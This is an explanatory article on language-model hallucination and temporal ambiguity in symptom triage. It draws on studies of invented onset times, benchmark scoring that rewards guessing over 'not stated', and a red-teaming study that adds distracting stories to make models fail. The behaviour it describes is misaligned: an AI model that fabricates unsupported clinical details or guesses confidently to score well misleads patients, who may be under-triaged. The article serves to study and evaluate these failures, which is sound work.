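# Hallucination and Temporal Ambiguity in Language Models Used for Symptom Triage

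## Symptom triage and the place of a language model in it

Symptom triage is the decision about how soon a person with symptoms needs medical care and where they should go for it. Nurses make this decision on telephone advice lines and when patients arrive at emergency departments. Many people now also ask a language model, a computer program that replies to text with text. Triage does not include diagnosis. Someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance whether the cause is a heart attack or something milder. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) likewise sorts patients' messages by the response they warrant, not by the underlying condition.

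A language model can add a medical detail that the patient never gave, or turn a vague or missing time into a definite one. Either error can change the urgency assigned to a case, because urgency depends heavily on when a symptom began and how it has changed since.

The triage decision is most explicit over the telephone. The nurse listens to the complaint, picks the guideline that covers it, and asks a list of questions ordered from the most urgent possibilities to the least. The first "yes" determines the level of care, as Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALLMTS*, which describes a system that automates the procedure.

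### Levels of urgency

A triage level is the urgency that a nurse, a doctor or a program assigns to a case. Zhou and Li use four levels for messages that patients write online.

| Triage level | When it applies | Typical cues |
|---|---|---|
| Care at home | The person can reasonably manage without clinical contact | Mild or self-limited problems, or ones a clinician has already seen |
| Routine appointment | The person needs a clinician, but not urgently | Persistent symptoms, prescription renewals, referrals |
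| Review within 24 to 48 hours | Symptoms are worrying or getting worse, but do not clearly need emergency care | Worsening pain, signs of infection, neurological symptoms that did not start suddenly |
| Emergency care | The condition may threaten life or leave little time for treatment | Severe chest pain, stroke-like symptoms, collapse |

Entries throughout the right-hand column refer to time. Suppose a man writes to a symptom service on a Tuesday evening: "My right hand went numb the other day and it's still clumsy. Do I need to see someone?" If the numbness came on within seconds, it looks like a stroke and belongs at the emergency level. If it developed over several days, the 24-to-48-hour level may fit. The choice depends on the onset, meaning when a symptom began and whether it began suddenly or gradually. Sudden numbness on one side is a red flag, a symptom that calls for urgent care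 until a clinician has ruled out a dangerous cause. The man doesn't say how quickly the numbness came on, so the service can't tell from his message whether he has a red flag.

Hospitals sort patients differently. The Emergency Severity Index, which 94% of US emergency departments use, has five levels, with 1 the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points, which the nurse takes in order:

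- A: A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention gets level 1.
- B: A patient in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress gets level 2.
- C: For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Several kinds mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
- D: The nurse checks the vital signs of these more stable patients and moves a patient up if the readings are dangerous.

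This index ranks people who have already come to the hospital, so it doesn't help decide whether they should have come. It also relies on vital signs and a nurse's direct observation, which a text message doesn't provide. A model's success at assigning index levels from nurses' notes therefore does not show that it can tell the man with the numb hand whether to go to the hospital. Nurses' decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging a model. The handbook cites studies in which nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time, and research in which they were accurate about 43% of the time at decision point B.

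### Errors in two directions

Under-triage means assigning a less urgent level than the case needs, and over-triage means assigning a more urgent one. Under-triage harms the patient, who stays at home with a condition that needed treatment. Over-triage affects more people, because the patient makes an unnecessary trip and everyone else in the emergency department waits longer. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites research that links crowded departments with delayed care and worse outcomes. It also draws a parallel with hospital alarms, which staff learn to override when too many of them need no response. Users might well come to treat an over-cautious chatbot the same way.

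Most writers on the subject, Zhou and Li among them, regard under-triage of urgent cases as the graver error. But a system that sends everybody to the emergency department never under-triages, and it is useless. That is why an evaluation needs two numbers:

Sensitivity = emergencies the system sends to emergency care ÷ all emergencies

Specificity = non-emergencies the system does not send to emergency care ÷ all non-emergencies

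*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) reports a test of Verily Health's Personal Health Assistant, a patient-facing tool built on a language model. Physicians judged 406 of the simulated cases to be urgent, and the tool gave 28 of them too low a triage level, so its sensitivity for urgent cases was 378 ÷ 406, or 93.1%. Of the 364 cases that the physicians judged less than urgent, the tool over-triaged 40. Some of those 40 may have moved only from home care to a routine appointment, so the specificity was at least 324 ÷ 364, or 89.0%. The tool missed the researchers' preset target of less than 5% for urgent under-triage but easily met their target of less than 30% for over-triage.

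Neither percentage shows what users would experience, because that also depends on how common emergencies are. The Verily test was designed so that more than half of its cases were urgent. If a service received 1,000 messages, 20 of them emergencies, a tool with the same rates would catch about 19 and miss one or two, while sending up to 108 other people to urgent care unnecessarily. The 93.1% sensitivity on emergencies also leaves out errors in less urgent cases. In the Verily test, the tool advised self-care in 56 of the 305 cases that needed a non-urgent appointment.

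### Chatbots, hospital support and note extraction

Discussions of "AI triage" often fail to distinguish between consumer chatbots, decision support for hospital staff, and software that extracts symptoms from clinical notes. With a consumer chatbot, the patient writes the input and reads the output without a clinician in between. With hospital decision support, a nurse has the patient in the room and can compare the model's suggestion with what she sees. In one such system, TriageAgent, which Janiszewski and colleagues describe among earlier work, several language-model agents debate which Emergency Severity Index level a patient should get. Note-extraction software turns a clinician's notes into a structured record of symptoms and dates. It need not assign any urgency, so a mistake can remain in the record until somebody relies on it.

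These uses overlap. ALLMTS extracts facts from a nurse's intake note and then produces a triage level. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a family doctor in rural Montana whose software drafts her visit notes, and an extraction program could later take such a note as input.

Good results on clear clinical summaries are weak evidence about how a chatbot will perform when it has only the patient's own words. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses a randomized study by Bean and colleagues. The model gave accurate triage advice when it worked alone from the written scenario, but its accuracy fell dramatically when members of the public typed in the information themselves, partly because they left things out. Ranji also covers a study of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health that found under-triage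 in over half of the emergency cases.

Consumer use is also the most widespread. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reports that 15% use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is effectively triage. It also reports that 25% use them to find out what is causing symptoms, and 34% use them for at least one of the eight health reasons in the survey. According to KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. That figure includes questions about lab results and healthy routines, so it is a poor measure of triage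 use.

### How a model comes to write a time nobody gave

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The program draws one token from that distribution, often favoring the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes the process in essentially this way. Suppose a model is summarizing the man's message and has written "Numbness of right hand, onset". Medical notes usually give a time next, so "two", "yesterday" and "sudden" may all be fairly likely, and "unclear" perhaps less so. If the program draws "two", "days ago" follows naturally. The summary can be faithful because the man's message is part of the text that shapes these probabilities, but no step compares the finished phrase with what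 he wrote.

Training can also encourage a model to guess. *Certainty robustness* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the training text, which rarely contains admissions of ignorance for a model to imitate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring contributes too. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. The guess tends to be specific, such as "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Developers can train models to guess less. OpenAI reports that its newer models are better at asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty in health conversations, though that does not establish how often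 a given triage system still guesses.

A hallucination, in triage, is plausible model output that is medically false or that has no support in what the patient said. This definition is wider than that of Kalai and colleagues, which covers only plausible falsehoods. The type that matters most for the man with the numb hand is the unsupported detail, which is a symptom, result, time or history that appears in the output but not in the input. If the model adds "two days ago", the detail is unsupported even if the numbness did begin two days ago, and the same guess could be wrong for the next patient.

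A patient's wording is temporally ambiguous when it leaves open when a symptom began, how long it lasted, whether it is still present or how it is changing. "The other day" is ambiguous in this sense, and so is a message that mentions no time at all. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the system preserves it or asks about it. If a model invents an onset time instead, it hallucinates and also resolves the ambiguity without evidence. Each problem can also occur alone, as when a model invents a fever, which involves no time, or when a program mishandles a vague time without inventing anything.

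### One message from intake to advice

The man's message first goes to intake, where the system collects the information it will use. Zhou and Li observe that patient messages often lack duration and severity, and this one also lacks the speed of onset. A conversational tool can ask for it. Hua and colleagues give an example with even less detail, in which a user says only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. They label the right response as asking for the missing information and giving brief safety precautions in the meantime. If the tool doesn't ask, the next stage of triage has to proceed without that information.

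That step is extraction, in which the model turns free text into fields. Both errors can enter here. "The other day" may become "two days ago", and "went numb" may become "gradual numbness". The model may record "no facial weakness", which the man never mentioned. It may also record the numbness as ongoing, although he said only that the hand is still clumsy. The design of the form affects the risk of such errors. ALLMTS fills in age and sex only when they are explicitly stated, and its onset field is optional. A required onset field would push the model to produce an onset even when the patient hadn't given one.

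The next step is choosing the urgency level, which some systems leave to the model. In ALLMTS, the model answers each guideline question true or false, and a fixed rule then picks the most urgent level with a "true" answer. The rule is exact, but its result depends on the model's answers. ALLMTS also counts anything the note does not mention as false. Janiszewski and colleagues say this suits the structured intake notes they tested. That seems fair, since a nurse writing such a note can ask about the important symptoms first. But the man's raw message doesn't say whether his symptoms began suddenly, so the same convention would treat them as not sudden. A possible stroke could then be assigned a less urgent level even though the model had invented nothing.

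Last, the model explains the advice to the patient, again in free text. It may tell the man that he can wait until Thursday because his numbness came on gradually, even if the onset field was empty. The explanation can also make the decision hard to find. When Hua and colleagues gave the dizziness message to ChatGPT-5.5, the reply opened with self-care advice, followed it with a long list of reasons to call 911, and asked the necessary questions only at the end. The explanation is the only part of the process that the man with the numb hand sees, so he can correct the onset the system assumed if the explanation states it, but not if it gives only the triage level.

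## Invented and unsupported medical content

The man with the numb hand wrote only two sentences, but a model that summarizes or answers them can make at least five kinds of error.

| Error | Example in the output | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical falsehood | "A stroke never affects just one hand." | It can |
| Unsupported detail | "No drooping of the face." | He didn't mention his face |
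| Distorted detail | "Left hand went numb." | He wrote "right" |
| Omission | "Right hand went numb the other day." | The hand is still clumsy |
| Faulty inference | "He managed to type a message, so a stroke is unlikely." | People can type during a stroke, and he may have used the other hand |

A reader can catch the remark about his face, the wrong hand and the missing clumsiness by comparing the output with the man's message, but needs medical knowledge to catch the false claim about strokes. *Generating medical errors*, an older article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes a real case of this kind, in which a model's answer about defibrillators failed to distinguish the newer biphasic type, which uses lower electric currents.

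A faulty inference is harder to catch because the facts behind it may all be right. In *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2025) gave four models a patient's account that included a swollen, painful leg and shortness of breath. The combination would worry a clinician because a clot in a leg vein can travel to the lungs and kill. OpenAI's GPT-4o did not connect the two symptoms and focused instead on a more conspicuous mention of angina.

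The omission in the table is not a hallucination, since the summary adds nothing to what the man wrote. But it can do the same damage, because a nurse who reads only that summary may think the hand has recovered.

### How published taxonomies sort these errors

Researchers have not settled on a definition of hallucination. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 publications, only five of which tested a model or system. They found that some authors use the term for fabricated content, while others use it for factual errors, conflict with a source, bad reasoning or false citations.

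Computer scientists often separate "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic kind with a model that miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes three categories of medical hallucination, taken from the MedHalu dataset: output that conflicts with medical knowledge, departs from the user's query, or contradicts something the model wrote earlier.

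A more detailed scheme comes from Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. They carried out a red-teaming study, meaning a deliberate attempt to make systems fail, and sorted medical hallucinations into seven categories:

- medical facts that are false or out of date
- citations that are wrong, misrepresented or made up
- faulty medical reasoning
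- context that the model neglects, distorts or fabricates
- unsafe recommendations
- failure to follow instructions
- other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex

The schemes differ on a summary that changes the man's "the other day" to "two days ago". The new wording doesn't contradict his message, so under the intrinsic and extrinsic division it counts as a hallucination only if the numbness began on some other day. MedHalu's middle category probably covers it as a departure from what he wrote. Pan and colleagues' scheme counts it as fabricated context, whether or not it is true. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as output that is factually wrong, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, in ways that could alter a clinical decision.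 Clinical evidence can't establish when one man's hand went numb, so their definition seems to cover "two days ago" only when it is wrong.

Pan and colleagues' scheme suits triage best on this point, because a lucky guess is still unsupported. But its seven categories are awkward for developers to use. The context category merges three rows of the table above, so a developer who learns that a model mishandled context in 20% of its answers can't tell whether it dropped symptoms or invented them, and the remedies differ. The categories also overlap. For example, telling the man to wait because his numbness "came on gradually" both fabricates context and gives unsafe advice.

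In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a language model answered questions about a fictional patient whose details came from a prepared script. When the model made up an answer that was not in the script, the assessors counted it as a problem only if it was medically unreasonable. That standard suits a teaching exercise, where a plausible blood pressure helps the lesson. In triage the patient is real, and a plausible blood pressure that nobody measured could send him to the wrong place for care.

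### Why a model fills the gap

A language model learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained only on true statements would still write some false ones.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and otherwise calls it an error. They then consider how this classifier would do on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. The two error rates are linked, approximately, like this:

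Rate of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes by the classifier

The exact version subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. The first is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. The second measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The first term is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects a name with a birthday, so a classifier that has never seen the date can only guess, and the model that generates the text makes errors as a result. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text.

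The time at which a patient's hand went numb is an extreme example of a fact that follows no pattern. It isn't in the training text, and it isn't in the prompt unless the patient states it. The training text does contain many descriptions of numb hands, and many of these concern carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist, which usually develops gradually and feels worse at night. A model is therefore likely to write "gradual onset" and "worse at night" whether or not they are true of this patient. A common pattern can even displace a fact that the patient stated. For example, HLTH (2026), a health-technology forum, describes models that attributed a cough to the blood-pressure drug enalapril although the cough began before the first dose.

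None of this makes hallucination inevitable, because the theorem covers pretrained models, which developers train further before release. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything, for example, would never hallucinate. But later training can also increase hallucination. Developers often guide this training with a reward model, a program that scores replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if those scores favor length and confidence over accuracy, the language model learns to produce detailed fabrications. It is not known how much each cause contributes, and Heydari and Alavi caution that researchers don't yet fully understand the mechanisms.

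### What a guess is worth on a test

Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods. Suppose a test includes the question of when the man's numbness began. The answer key has a date because somebody has since interviewed him, but the model is given only his message. Its best guess, "two days ago", has a 40% chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "not stated" earn 0. The guess therefore has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Even with a 1% chance of being right, it would have a higher expected score than "not stated".

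A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. If *p* is the chance that the guess is right and *L* is the number of points that a wrong answer costs, then:

Expected score of a guess = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, the test-maker sets the penalty to *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score at 40% confidence |
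|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 |

(The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Their formula gives 3, the value in the 2026 article.)

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined for the preprint, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Such scoring can rank a model higher even when it makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors.

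In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The remedy reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. This is good evidence that the usual scores discourage developers from adopting a fix, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from those scores.

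When a triage program extracts facts from the man's message, "not stated" is the correct answer for the onset, not an admission of ignorance as it would be in a quiz, and a test can give it full credit. But if every test case is a complete vignette, a short written patient case that always includes an onset, "not stated" never earns credit. A developer who tunes a system on such cases may train it out of giving the only correct answer for the man's message.

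Using the same penalty for every error is also too crude for medicine. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the harm an error does depends on the setting. For example, overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. In triage, recording sudden numbness as "gradual" is worse than the reverse, because it leads to under-triage.

### Missing knowledge or bad reasoning

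Kim and colleagues found that general-purpose models hallucinated less than models specialized for medicine, which is evidence against the idea that models hallucinate mainly because they lack medical knowledge. They tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones on seven tasks that covered medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6% with ordinary prompting, while MedGemma, a medical model also from Google, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

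Four specialized models are a small sample, and Pan and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction. In their study, medically tuned models hallucinated in 64% of answers and general-purpose models in 67%. MedGemma also outperformed the general model Google built it from in every category. Medical tuning may improve a given model without making it as good as a stronger one, so the label "medical" is a weak guide for choosing a triage model.

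Kim and colleagues also had physicians audit the remaining hallucinations. They traced 64% to 72% of these to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, such as putting events in the wrong order or mistaking one for the cause of another, rather than to gaps in knowledge. The study's tasks based on case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* included ordering events in time and listing possible diagnoses.

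This is probably the most important finding for triage, which depends heavily on when things happened. However, the percentages are shares of the errors, not of the answers, so a model that rarely erred could have the same split. They also combine causal and temporal failures, so the number of purely temporal ones is unknown. Heydari and Alavi add that the qualitative sample had only 20 cases from the journal and that the reviewers agreed only moderately. Published case reports are also long and intricate, whereas the man's message has hardly any events to put in order, so invention may well be the bigger risk with input like his.

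The same study surveyed 70 clinicians. Of those who answered, 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Some respondents presumably skipped questions, since neither percentage gives a whole number of people out of 70. The survey shows that clinicians who use these tools are familiar with the problem. It doesn't measure how often hallucinations occur, since a doctor who has seen one in a year of daily use counts the same as one who sees them every morning. According to Heydari and Alavi, most respondents also came from regions with strong AI infrastructure.

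All the model results in this study are for systems from 2025 or earlier, so they shouldn't replace testing of a model that a triage service uses now.

### False details in the input

Sometimes the input already contains the false detail, as when a patient misremembers the name of a test or repeats a condition that another chatbot made up. In *Multi model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar and colleagues tested how models respond to such details. They wrote 300 simulated vignettes, checked by physicians, that each included one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Every vignette had a short and a long version with the same medical content. Six models, prompted in several ways, repeated or elaborated on the fabricated item in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt written to discourage this reduced the average from 66% to 44%.

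These rates measure how often a model accepts false information in its input, not how often it invents something when nobody has misled it. The output in these experiments agrees with the input, so a program that compares a summary with the patient's message would find the fictitious condition in both and not flag it. Catching it requires a check against medical knowledge, such as a lookup in a list of recognized conditions. A system can also reject a false condition without being asked to. Heydari and Alavi describe a urology assistant with access to reference documents that detected a made-up disease, "Aadhises", and declined to answer, though that is one success with one fake disease. They also describe a pharmacy study in which only one of eight AI systems detected that a patient's diagnosis did not fit the patient's sex.

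A triage service should not discard what a patient reports merely because it sounds odd. If the man had written that his doctor once diagnosed "Hartwell's palsy", a name that appears in no textbook, the service should record that he said so, leave the name out of its reasoning, and base the urgency on the numbness.

### Noisy patient narratives

Patients also tell stories in which slang, strong emotion and irrelevant detail obscure their symptoms. Shen and colleagues wrote 20 short test cases that imitate this and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-Max. Two experienced physicians graded each answer from 0 to 4, where 0 was best. Totals ranged from 16 for Qwen3-Max to 32 for Gemini 2.5, out of a possible 80.

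The four models did worst on the four cases that tested whether they could separate medical facts from irrelevant material, averaging 9 penalty points out of 16. In the case with the most irrelevant detail about the patient's life, three of the models got the worst possible grade, and GPT-4o got a 2. On the cases that mixed facts with feelings, GPT-4o and DeepSeek often included emotional description in what should have been a medical summary.

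A model could mistake an irrelevant detail for a symptom. If the man had added that he was exhausted from planning his sister's wedding, a summary might list "fatigue", and a nurse would then read it as part of his illness. But the physicians' grades combine several failures, including missed symptoms and wrong priorities, and don't count invented symptoms separately. Shen and colleagues show that extraction can break down in heavy noise, but they don't measure how often the model fabricates symptoms when it does. They also tested each skill on four cases, so one bad answer changes a score substantially.

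Pan and colleagues put similar pressure on models with an automated attacker. It used 192 open-ended health cases with grading criteria written by physicians, such as "refer to emergency department". When a model met a criterion, the attacker tried to make it fail by adding a distracting story, a misleading cue or something physiologically impossible to the case. It succeeded 76% of the time on average against the six strongest models. Ordinary patients don't adapt their stories to defeat a model, so a triage service should expect to fail much less often, but the rewritten cases are useful for testing it.

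### Why published rates differ so much

Both large studies included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found hallucinations in about 12% of its answers with ordinary prompting. Pan and colleagues found that every model they tested hallucinated in more than half of the cases.

Much of that gap comes from the choice of questions. Pan and colleagues measured hallucination with 131 prompts that they had selected because two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hallucinated on every one. Hallucination rates on these prompts averaged 62.6% for nine proprietary models and 72.5% for six open-source ones. These rates are reasonable for comparing models, but they don't predict what share of patients would get a false answer.

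The likely errors also depend on the task. A model that answers from memory can get the medicine wrong, while one that rewrites a text it has been given mainly risks adding, changing or dropping something. *MedVAL-Bench*, a benchmark in which 12 physicians judged generated text, largely covers rewriting tasks, such as turning a doctor-patient conversation into a note or translating a hospital record into Spanish. Good scores on it would be relevant to the intake step of a triage system but would be weak evidence that the system's medical advice is true.

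The reported hallucination rate also depends on the unit that researchers count. Suppose a summary makes 20 separate claims and each has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that the summary contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The same model could therefore be reported as having a hallucination rate of 2% per claim or 33% per summary. The per-summary rate is usually the better measure of the risk to a patient, since one wrong claim can be enough to change the triage level. But it also rises with the length of the summary, so it penalizes a system that writes more.

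Automated graders introduce errors of their own. Pan and colleagues used a group of language models to detect hallucinations. On 260 test answers it was right 81.9% of the time. It caught 83.2% of the hallucinations, which implies that it correctly passed about 80.6% of the sound answers. Anyone who knows these two rates can correct a measured rate for them:

Corrected rate = (measured rate + share of sound answers passed − 1) ÷ (share of hallucinations caught + share of sound answers passed − 1)

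The averages for the nine proprietary and six open-source models combine to a measured rate of about 66.6%. The formula corrects this to (0.666 + 0.806 − 1) ÷ (0.832 + 0.806 − 1), or roughly 74%, which matches the article's headline figure. The correction may be optimistic, because the sound answers used to test the detector were near-ideal, and ordinary answers are probably harder to classify.

Publication dates can also mislead about how recent the tested models are. Pan and colleagues' article appeared in July 2026, but its models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 or before. NeuronFeed's *New benchmark reveals AI models hallucinate* covers one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports hallucinations, mostly unsupported claims, in 45% of 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials. That figure deserves little weight because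 it comes from a news item that doesn't name the institution behind the study. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which could hallucinate less often.

Disagreement over reasonable inference is the hardest to remove. The man wrote that his hand is "clumsy". Summarizing this as "reduced dexterity" only rephrases him, but "weakness" is an inference, since numbness can also make a hand clumsy. A strict grader would mark "weakness" as unsupported, while a lenient one would let it pass. Physicians differ in the same way. *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians compared statements with patients' health records. They agreed 88.7% of the time when at least one judged a statement supported, but only between 31% and 34% of the time when at least one judged it unsupported or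 not addressed in the record.

Agreement was highest, at 88.5%, for single claims from model-written text, and fell to 66.9% for whole sentences written by people. Shorter units may be easier to judge, but the comparison can't show this because authorship changed along with length. For a triage system, a rule written before grading starts can prevent some of these disagreements. It might allow "reduced dexterity" for "clumsy" but not "weakness", and forbid any onset that the patient did not give.

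## Vague or missing symptom times

If a man reports a numb hand without saying when it started, a rule against inventing onset times keeps a made-up "two days ago" out of the summary. But the onset time is still missing, and his triage level depends on it. The level also depends on other facts about time, and patients leave many of them out.

### Time facts that change urgency

| Time fact | More urgent | Less urgent |
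|---|---|---|
| When the symptom began | Fainted this morning | Fainted once, ten years ago |
| Suddenness | Headache that peaked within seconds | Headache that built up over an afternoon |
| Duration | Chest pressure for the past 20 minutes | Chest twinge that lasted a second |
| Course | Rash that spreads by the hour | Rash that hasn't changed in months |
| Recurrence | Third asthma attack this week | First mild attack in a year |
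| Still present | Nosebleed that won't stop | Nosebleed that has stopped |

*BayesBench* (2026) tests how models update their judgment as a case unfolds over several turns. Its rubric treats sudden onset and rapid progression as alarming and a long, stable duration as reassuring. But it rates each fact as if a clinician had heard nothing else, and what one fact about timing means can depend on another. An unchanged cough is reassuring after two days but needs a doctor after two months.

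Whether a symptom is still present is especially easy to misread, because some symptoms still need urgent care after they stop. A transient ischemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain, causes stroke-like symptoms that then disappear. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, which gives the reasoning behind the reference labels (the triage levels counted as correct) for 39 test cases, includes a 45-year-old whose left arm went numb twice in one week, for about 15 minutes each time. The patient now feels fine, but the reference label is care within 24 to 48 hours or emergency care. According to an American statement cited in the document, the risk of a stroke in the 24 hours after a TIA is about 4%, roughly twice the 24-hour risk of a heart attack or death in patients who arrive with an acute coronary syndrome.

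Under the April 2022 version of the stroke guideline from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), clinicians should refer anyone with a suspected TIA immediately, so that a specialist sees the person within 24 hours of the start of symptoms. They should not use a risk score to decide that somebody can wait. The time limit rules out a routine appointment, but whether the patient should go to the emergency department depends on whether a clinic can see them in time, which a chatbot can't know.

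NICE also says that people aged 45 or over with visible blood in their urine need an urgent cancer referral (within two weeks) if they have no urinary infection, or if the bleeding persists or returns after successful treatment of one. So if a 50-year-old writes that the bleeding has started "again", they may need a cancer referral rather than treatment for an infection.

NICE revises its guidelines, so a developer who programs either limit should copy it from the current edition and record that edition's date. The TIA recommendation doesn't give a time after which a past episode stops being urgent, so a service that wants a cut-off, such as one week, has to agree on it with clinicians.

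### Four ways a time can be unclear

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "A while ago" | A narrower answer from the patient |
| Relative | "Since my last visit" | The date of the visit |
| Missing | "My arm is numb" | Any statement about time |
| Conflicting | "It started yesterday", then "I've had this all week" | The patient's explanation |

*TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions about when household events happened, separates explicit dates from relative and vague expressions. It also divides relative expressions by the knowledge needed to interpret them. A program can turn "yesterday" into a date using the timestamp of the patient's message. Interpreting "since my last visit" also requires the patient's appointment record, which a consumer chatbot usually lacks. No record can turn "a while ago" into a date, because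 the phrase has no exact boundary.

Relative times also go out of date. If the man writes "two days ago" on Tuesday and a program copies the phrase into a note that a nurse reads on Friday, the nurse will date the symptom three days too late. Aggarwal, Thukral and Chatterjee (2025) ran into a related problem in *MHINDR* when they used a language model to build timelines from mental-health posts on Reddit. The dates of the posts got mixed up with the times people mentioned in them.

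Missing times were far more common in that material, where only 10.65% of the posts contained an explicit reference to time. The researchers had the model label the rest "No Timeline". When they pooled each person's posts, they could produce some kind of time summary for 92.46% of the 200 users. People asking for triage may well mention time more often than people describing their lives on a forum, so the 10.65% is a poor estimate for a symptom service. The contrast between the two percentages is more useful because it shows that a single message can lack a time that the same person would readily give elsewhere.

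Conflicting symptom times need careful handling because both may be true. For example, a patient's arm may have tingled all week and gone numb yesterday. A program that keeps only the latest time loses the week of tingling, and one that keeps only the earliest time makes the numbness look a week old.

### How long ago is "recently"?

The time span that people mean by a vague word depends on what they are talking about. In *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025), Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues analyze a survey about six events, such as a birthday and a marriage. For each event, 100 native English speakers judged sentences like "Tom had his birthday recently" after learning how long ago the birthday was. The researchers then fitted a model with two parts:

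Fit of the word = *W*(*E*(*t*))

Here *t* is the time since the event. *E* converts *t* into a number between 0.5 (just now) and 1 (very long ago), using a different scale for each event. *W* is a bell-shaped curve, different for each word, that gives the fit from 0 to 1. The published values for *E* and *W* imply roughly the following times.

| Event | Fit of "recently" falls to 0.5 after | "Some time ago" fits best at |
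|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Birthday | 1 month | 5 to 6 months |
| Marriage | 7 to 8 months | 3 to 4 years |

A fixed dictionary entry such as "recently = within three days" would therefore be wrong for most events. The article cites earlier research that attributes the difference to how long an event lasts and how often it happens. If the same holds for symptoms, "I had a headache recently" could mean a shorter time when said by someone who gets headaches every week than by someone who rarely gets them. Neither this survey nor the ones for TRAVELER asked about symptoms, so this is a guess.

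For TRAVELER, 50 native speakers rated how well time expressions fit each of seven household events. The median fit of "a long time ago" was 0.75 for a risotto eaten one week earlier. The meaning of the phrase depends on the event, and a patient who fainted a week ago would hardly say it happened "a long time ago".

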